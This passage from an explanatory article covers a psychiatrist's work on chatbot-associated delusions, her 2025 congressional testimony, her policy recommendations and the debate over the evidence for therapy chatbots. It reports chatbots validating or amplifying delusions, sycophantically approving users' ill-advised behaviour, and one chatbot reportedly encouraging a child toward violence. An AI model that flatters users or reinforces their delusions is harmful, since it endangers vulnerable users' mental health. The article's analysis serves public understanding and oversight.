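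Wei's caution has held up well, because the clinical evidence supports "amplified by AI" more strongly than "induced by AI". Morrin reached a similar view in a 2026 paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. According to Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking*, Morrin wrote that chatbots might validate or amplify delusions, particularly in users already vulnerable to psychosis. Amplification is still dangerous, since it can worsen an odd idea until the person needs hospital care, and many vulnerable people don't know they are vulnerable. To find out whether chatbots also cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, researchers would need to follow a large group of users over time and compare heavy users with similar people who use chatbots little.

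### Objections to the name

Some researchers who take the problem seriously dislike the term "AI psychosis". Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, object that it implies a cause nobody has established. The term is also imprecise, because most reported cases involve delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thought of a typical psychosis, and the public also applies it to mania and intense emotional dependence. Focusing on psychosis could distract from other harms, such as a chatbot endlessly reassuring someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

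*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses "AI delusions" instead of "AI psychosis" because it describes a symptom without implying a diagnosis. This seems the better term for most of the cases Wei described. Au Yeung and colleagues prefer "AI-associated psychosis", which is clumsier but implies only that AI use and psychosis occur together.

A new diagnosis may not be necessary either. Psychiatrists already record what may have triggered or prolonged an episode, such as drug use, and they could record chatbot use in the same way. But Au Yeung and colleagues also see a case for recognising the condition. A familiar name prompts doctors to ask about chatbots, lets regulators count cases as they count the side effects of medicines, and puts pressure on developers. The researchers also think something about these delusions is new. People have long had delusions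 about technology, but a chatbot can help someone work out the details of a delusion, which a radio or television could not.

Besides the 28 patients with AI psychosis, Bergson and colleagues found another 28 in the Vanderbilt records who had delusions about AI but showed no sign of having used it. A doctor who judged only by the content of the delusion would have given both groups the same label and blamed a chatbot for the illness of people who may never have talked to one.

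## Testimony to Congress in November 2025 and work since

On 18 November 2025, four weeks after the last of the five columns, Wei testified before the Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The other witnesses were John Torous, a psychiatrist who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and Jennifer King, who studies data privacy at Stanford University. All three spoke under oath. Members of Congress use such hearings to gather information, but a hearing can't change the law by itself.

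Before the hearing, majority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee introduced members to the four areas of psychological risk from Wei's September column in a background memo dated 14 November, which named Wei as their author. The four areas sort other people's findings, so the memo's use of them shows that staff found the scheme convenient but adds no evidence that the risks are common. Wei's oral statement also used the four areas, rather than the three in the written testimony.

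### Use and benefits

Wei opened the oral statement with an estimate that 25 to 50% of people now turn to chatbots for mental health support. Scripps News' *Lawmakers press tech and health experts on AI safety and data privacy* repeated the figure, and a member of the subcommittee based a question on it. The estimate can hardly describe the whole population, since a 2025 Pew survey cited in the staff memo found that only 34% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, for any purpose. The upper end more likely describes a narrower group, such as people who already use chatbots.

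Wei is more careful in her written testimony, which also includes company figures. Anthropic reported that 2.9% of conversations with Claude directly served emotional or psychological needs, and a study of ChatGPT found that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. These percentages can be small even if many people occasionally ask for comfort, because they are shares of conversations and messages rather than of people. For example, a survey would fully count someone who uses ChatGPT mostly for work but sometimes confides in it, even though that person's few personal messages would barely affect the company's percentage.

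Wei lists more benefits than the press coverage suggests. General-purpose chatbots can explain a diagnosis, suggest ways of coping, help someone prepare for a difficult conversation and point them to care. In one study of students who used AI companions, 3% said the companion had helped stop suicidal thoughts. In a randomised trial with 30 autistic adolescents and adults, a specialised chatbot helped participants give more empathetic replies in conversation. Wei described the research on companions for older people as very early and small, which is also true of the autism trial.

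For therapy chatbots, Wei relied mainly on the Therabot trial, the pooled review of 18 trials by Wenjun Zhong and colleagues, and the study of women in a war zone. The review showed no significant benefit at three months, possibly because the effect fades or because too few trials followed people that long to detect a smaller effect. Wei concluded only that longer studies are necessary.

The war-zone study compared a chatbot with human therapists, a more demanding test than comparing it with a waitlist, and the chatbot did worse. But Wei mentions no third group that went without help, and without one the study can't show how much of the fall in its chatbot users' anxiety was due to the chatbot. Their anxiety also depended on the war, which may have eased or worsened by the fourth week.

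Wei also told the subcommittee about a woman in her early twenties who said ChatGPT understood her better than her friends did. She spent hours talking to it over the next few weeks, until she realised that it couldn't offer the depth of a human relationship. Wei didn't say whether the woman was a patient.

Wei cited the 50% figure for sycophancy from Cheng and colleagues. The figure is relative, so if people approved of the behaviour in 40 cases out of 100, chatbots would approve in 60. In the oral statement, Wei applied it to "ill-advised behaviors", a much wider category than the manipulative or deceptive scenarios in the written testimony. A later Psychology Today column by another writer describes a 2026 Stanford study by Cheng and colleagues, probably the published version of the preprint Wei cited. In that study, people who received sycophantic replies about a personal conflict became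 more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. This is closer to the harm Wei was worried about, because it concerns the effect of flattery on the user.

### Seven recommendations

Wei's written testimony ends with seven measures.

| Measure | What Wei proposed |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Companies disclose a chatbot's intended uses, known mental health risks, training data and crisis protocol |
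| Informed consent | Users get a plain explanation of what the chatbot can and can't do |
| Independent validation | Outside experts test chatbots marketed for mental health, and repeat the tests as the models change |
| Human oversight | Conversations about mental health have a route to a human reviewer, and companies keep anonymised logs of crises |
| Privacy | Companies filter out sensitive data, make it easy to opt out and collect no data from children by default |
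| Ethical design | Chatbots respect healthy boundaries and use no tricks to prolong a conversation |
| Continued research | Developers and users report harms, and researchers work with regulators to find out which rules help |

The request for transparency is the most concrete, because it names the figures that would help outsiders judge a chatbot's risks:

- how many users discuss their emotions or mental health
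- how often users show signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or psychosis, and how the chatbot responds
- how many report distress or dependence
- how many become attached to the chatbot as if it were a person, or use it immersively
- how many use it for emotional support for long periods or have trouble stopping

OpenAI had published one figure of this type a few weeks earlier. Torous writes in *Written Statement of John Torous MD MBI* that the company reported more than a million people a week having conversations with ChatGPT that include explicit signs of suicidal planning. Readers can't tell much about safety from this figure alone, because it doesn't show how ChatGPT replied. In her second item, Wei asks for both the number of such conversations and how the chatbot responded.

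Attachment is harder to measure. Two companies could define it differently and publish rates that can't be compared, and a company that looked less carefully would appear safer. As a partial remedy, King (2025), in *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users*, proposed standard reporting categories for every developer and public reports that include harms as users experience them.

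Wei would require independent validation of chatbots "marketed for mental health purposes". This would miss the general-purpose chatbots that most people use when they look to a chatbot for support, because nobody markets them that way. Torous told the subcommittee that some companies promise to reduce stress instead of anxiety, or to improve mood instead of treating depression, so that their products count as wellness tools and escape regulation as medical devices. A rule that depends on marketing would give more companies a reason to do this.

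Wei's human oversight measure would apply to general-purpose chatbots, since it covers any that engage in emotional support. It would be expensive, because a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning on ChatGPT alone, and even a brief human review of each case would take a very large staff. Strangers would also read some of people's most private conversations, which is hard to reconcile with the call for stronger privacy. Removing names from the crisis logs would help protect privacy in later research, but not when someone has to intervene.

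Wei expressed doubt about one popular measure, reminding users that a chatbot is an AI and not a person. In the written testimony, Wei said that a reminder suited to the situation probably works better than a general notice, but that there is little or no research suggesting that either kind reduces dependence or overuse, or improves users' grip on reality. At the hearing, Wei added that some people with delusions about a chatbot believe it is godlike, and a message that it isn't human doesn't contradict that belief.

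The other witnesses were divided on this. Torous thought a permanent "this is a bot" label was crude but cheap, and worth having until something better came along. King, who has studied disclosures, warned that people don't notice them or don't take them seriously. Wei's doubt seems well founded for people with delusions and for those who love a chatbot while knowing what it is. A label could still help a child, or an adult who has been led to believe they are talking to a licensed therapist.

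Because each safeguard is imperfect, Wei suggested combining them, as hospitals do. In what patient safety experts call the Swiss cheese model, every layer of protection has holes, but an error reaches the patient only if it passes through a hole in every layer. Scripps News credited the comparison to several witnesses, but only Wei makes it in Rev's transcript of the session, *Chatbot Congressional Hearing*.

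The model works best when the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose two filters each miss one dangerous conversation in ten. If their misses are unrelated, only one in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same conversations, the second filter adds nothing. Torous told members that a chatbot's safeguards tend to disappear in conversations that go on for days or weeks. Several layers built into the same chatbot could therefore fail together. Parental controls, time limits and human reviewers are better candidates for extra layers because they don't depend on the chatbot's own behaviour.

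Wei endorsed no particular bill and often described measures mildly, as "useful" or "helpful", and said more research was needed to show which rules work. California had passed SB 243, which King said requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. This requirement resembles Wei's crisis logs but predates her testimony. King thought the law imperfect and urged Congress to go further. The federal chatbot measures that members mentioned were still bills or plans for bills. One was the AWARE Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission produce guidance on chatbots for parents, teachers and children.

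### Questions from the subcommittee

Most of the questions to Wei were about children. Asked how extended chatbot use affects adolescents in the long term, Wei replied, "Unfortunately, we don't know." Wei advised parents to watch for a child who has trouble ending conversations, loses sleep or neglects schoolwork because of them, or withdraws from family and friends. Parents can notice these signs without reading the conversations, which is useful because OpenAI's parental controls, for example, don't show parents what their child has written.

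Wei also suggested that parents would benefit from independent ratings of each chatbot's mental health risks. When Erin Houchin, a Republican from Indiana, asked whether chatbots should direct users in danger to a suicide hotline, Wei said this was the minimum and that some people wanted a human to step in for the highest-risk users, so that the outcome wouldn't depend on the user clicking a button.

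Wei gave two answers on age checks that are hard to reconcile. Early in the hearing, Wei praised OpenAI for a system that identifies teenagers and refuses to discuss suicide methods with them, even if they say it is for a play. Wei described this as though teenagers could no longer get around the rule. In the written testimony, Wei said only that some companies have added safeguards to limit the problem. Later, Wei told the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, that age verification is not very reliable, citing a former medical school classmate who specialises in adolescent medicine. The reliable systems need biometric data such as face scans, which means collecting more sensitive data from children. If the second answer is right, OpenAI's safeguard protects only the teenagers its system identifies.

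Torous objected on more basic grounds. He said age checks keep children away from a product that responds badly to them, and that it would be better to find out why it does. King preferred the approach California had just taken, in which a parent sets the child's age on the phone or tablet and the device passes it on to the apps.

Gary Palmer, a Republican from Alabama, asked the question that drew most directly on Wei's legal training. He described a Texas case in which a chatbot reportedly encouraged an autistic child to be violent towards their parents, and asked what liability a company would have if it did nothing and someone later carried out such an attack. Wei said that the available claims depend on the state, and that some states might extend product liability to chatbots. Product liability makes a manufacturer responsible for harm from a defective product, often without proof of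 carelessness. Whether it applies depends partly on whether a court sees a chatbot as a product or as something closer to a service or speech.

Wei said the test for a claim that the company failed to intervene might be whether the risk was reasonably foreseeable. Palmer thought wide press coverage had put every company on notice, which is roughly how a plaintiff would argue. Wei's answer was sound but brief. Wei cited no case and did not know whether Texas law would allow a product claim. When Palmer asked whether chatbots record conversations in the room, Wei first said "I believe they do", then passed the question to King, who explained that it depends on the app.

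Wei's written testimony also discusses two legal duties that apply to therapists but not to chatbots. Therapists must keep confidences, and in certain cases, such as suspected child abuse, they must report what they hear. Wei added that patients who also confide in a chatbot may weaken their relationship with their therapist, a risk that discussions of people without a therapist tend to leave out.

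Wei told Troy Balderson, a Republican from Ohio, that nobody knew how common AI psychosis was, or whether chatbots caused it or were "fanning the flames". Rick Allen, a Republican from Georgia, asked what Congress should require of companies to prevent such harm. Wei asked first for information on how often crises occur, how companies handle them, and how many users lose touch with reality. This cautious answer is consistent with Wei's view of the evidence, but it would leave the chatbots unchanged for the time being.

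### The disagreement with Torous

Wei and Torous agreed on most of the risks but differed on the benefits. Wei called the Therabot research "promising". Torous told the subcommittee that no well-designed, peer-reviewed and replicated research shows that any chatbot making mental health claims meaningfully improves clinical outcomes.

Wei and Torous were partly talking about the same trial. Torous did not name Therabot in his written statement, but his example of weak evidence is a trial of a chatbot for depression and anxiety, and his footnote leads to a published letter about the Therabot study. He objected that the control group had been on a waitlist, and that "everything beats a waitlist control". Wei also mentioned the waitlist, in a footnote to the written testimony and at the hearing, but treated it as a limitation of a good result, whereas Torous treated it as a reason not to count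 the result as evidence of benefit.

At the hearing, Torous said he would like to see a trial in which one group received therapy from a chatbot while another talked to ChatGPT about the weather. He wanted other researchers to then repeat the trial, and joked that a middle school science class would ask for as much.

The Therabot trial appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but it does not meet Torous's standard for good design, and nobody had replicated it. His statement could therefore be true even if a chatbot works, as long as nobody has proved it yet. He also acknowledged that millions of Americans find some support in AI, and that his own team's research had found benefits.

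Torous's standard is better for deciding what a company may tell its customers, since a person with severe depression who relies on an unproven chatbot may put off treatment that works. Wei's "promising" is fair as a reason to run more trials, and Wei's third recommendation, independent validation, would in practice require much of what Torous wanted. The main risk in Wei's version is that listeners remember the percentages. In the oral statement, Wei said that a chatbot had reduced depression by about 50%, then added the qualification about the waitlist in half a sentence.

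Torous and Wei also emphasized different institutions. Torous asked Congress to fund research through the National Institutes of Health, help companies share data securely with researchers, and give the Food and Drug Administration flexibility to regulate software that keeps changing after approval. Wei's recommendations focus on what companies should disclose and how they should design their chatbots. Research funding may be more urgent than Wei's measures, because several of them depend on questions that only research can answer, including whether reminders and age checks work.

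### The newsletter and consulting

Wei has continued to write about AI in the newsletter *AI & Mental Health*. Reletter lists five recent issues, published about a month apart, apparently in 2026. The earliest, "The Insight Gap in AI Delusions", opens with a parent watching a son who believes that his life's work is to solve a problem in metaphysics with mathematics. He discusses the problem with a chatbot and eventually leaves his job to work on it. In psychiatry, insight means a patient's awareness of being ill. The case fits the pattern of special discoveries that Wei had described to Congress, but the title emphasizes the user's loss of insight rather than the chatbot's behavior.

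The next issue, "AI and the Wisdom of Uncertainty", moves from illness to ordinary users. It starts from a study in which researchers asked people obscure questions about films. Those with access to AI-generated answers were less willing to admit that they didn't know, even when the AI's answers were wrong. Wei's subtitle calls for "epistemic resilience", which presumably means the ability to stay unsure until there is a good reason to believe something.

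"The 'Good Enough' AI", the latest of the five, begins with the psychoanalyst D. W. Winnicott, who argued in 1953 that a child needs a "good enough" mother, not a perfect one. He held that a parent who meets every need at first and then gradually fails to do so lets the child learn to cope with frustration. On this view, a companion that never disappoints anyone would be poor preparation for relationships with other people, which fits Wei's objection at the hearing that a child's bond with a chatbot is "frictionless".

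Wei's emphasis appears to have changed in these issues. In 2025 Wei wrote mostly about acute dangers, such as missed suicide risk and delusions, and about what companies should do. In the newer pieces Wei writes more about how people think and relate to others when an agreeable answer is always available, and draws more on the psychodynamic tradition in which Wei practises. Wei's author line on Reletter now includes the phrase "Cognitive and Emotional Integrity in the AI Era".

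The undated HuffPost article *'AI Psychosis' Is A Real Problem* describes Wei as an AI and mental health consultant and the founder of The Psychology of AI. In the article, Wei takes the same position on whether chatbots cause delusions as in the testimony.
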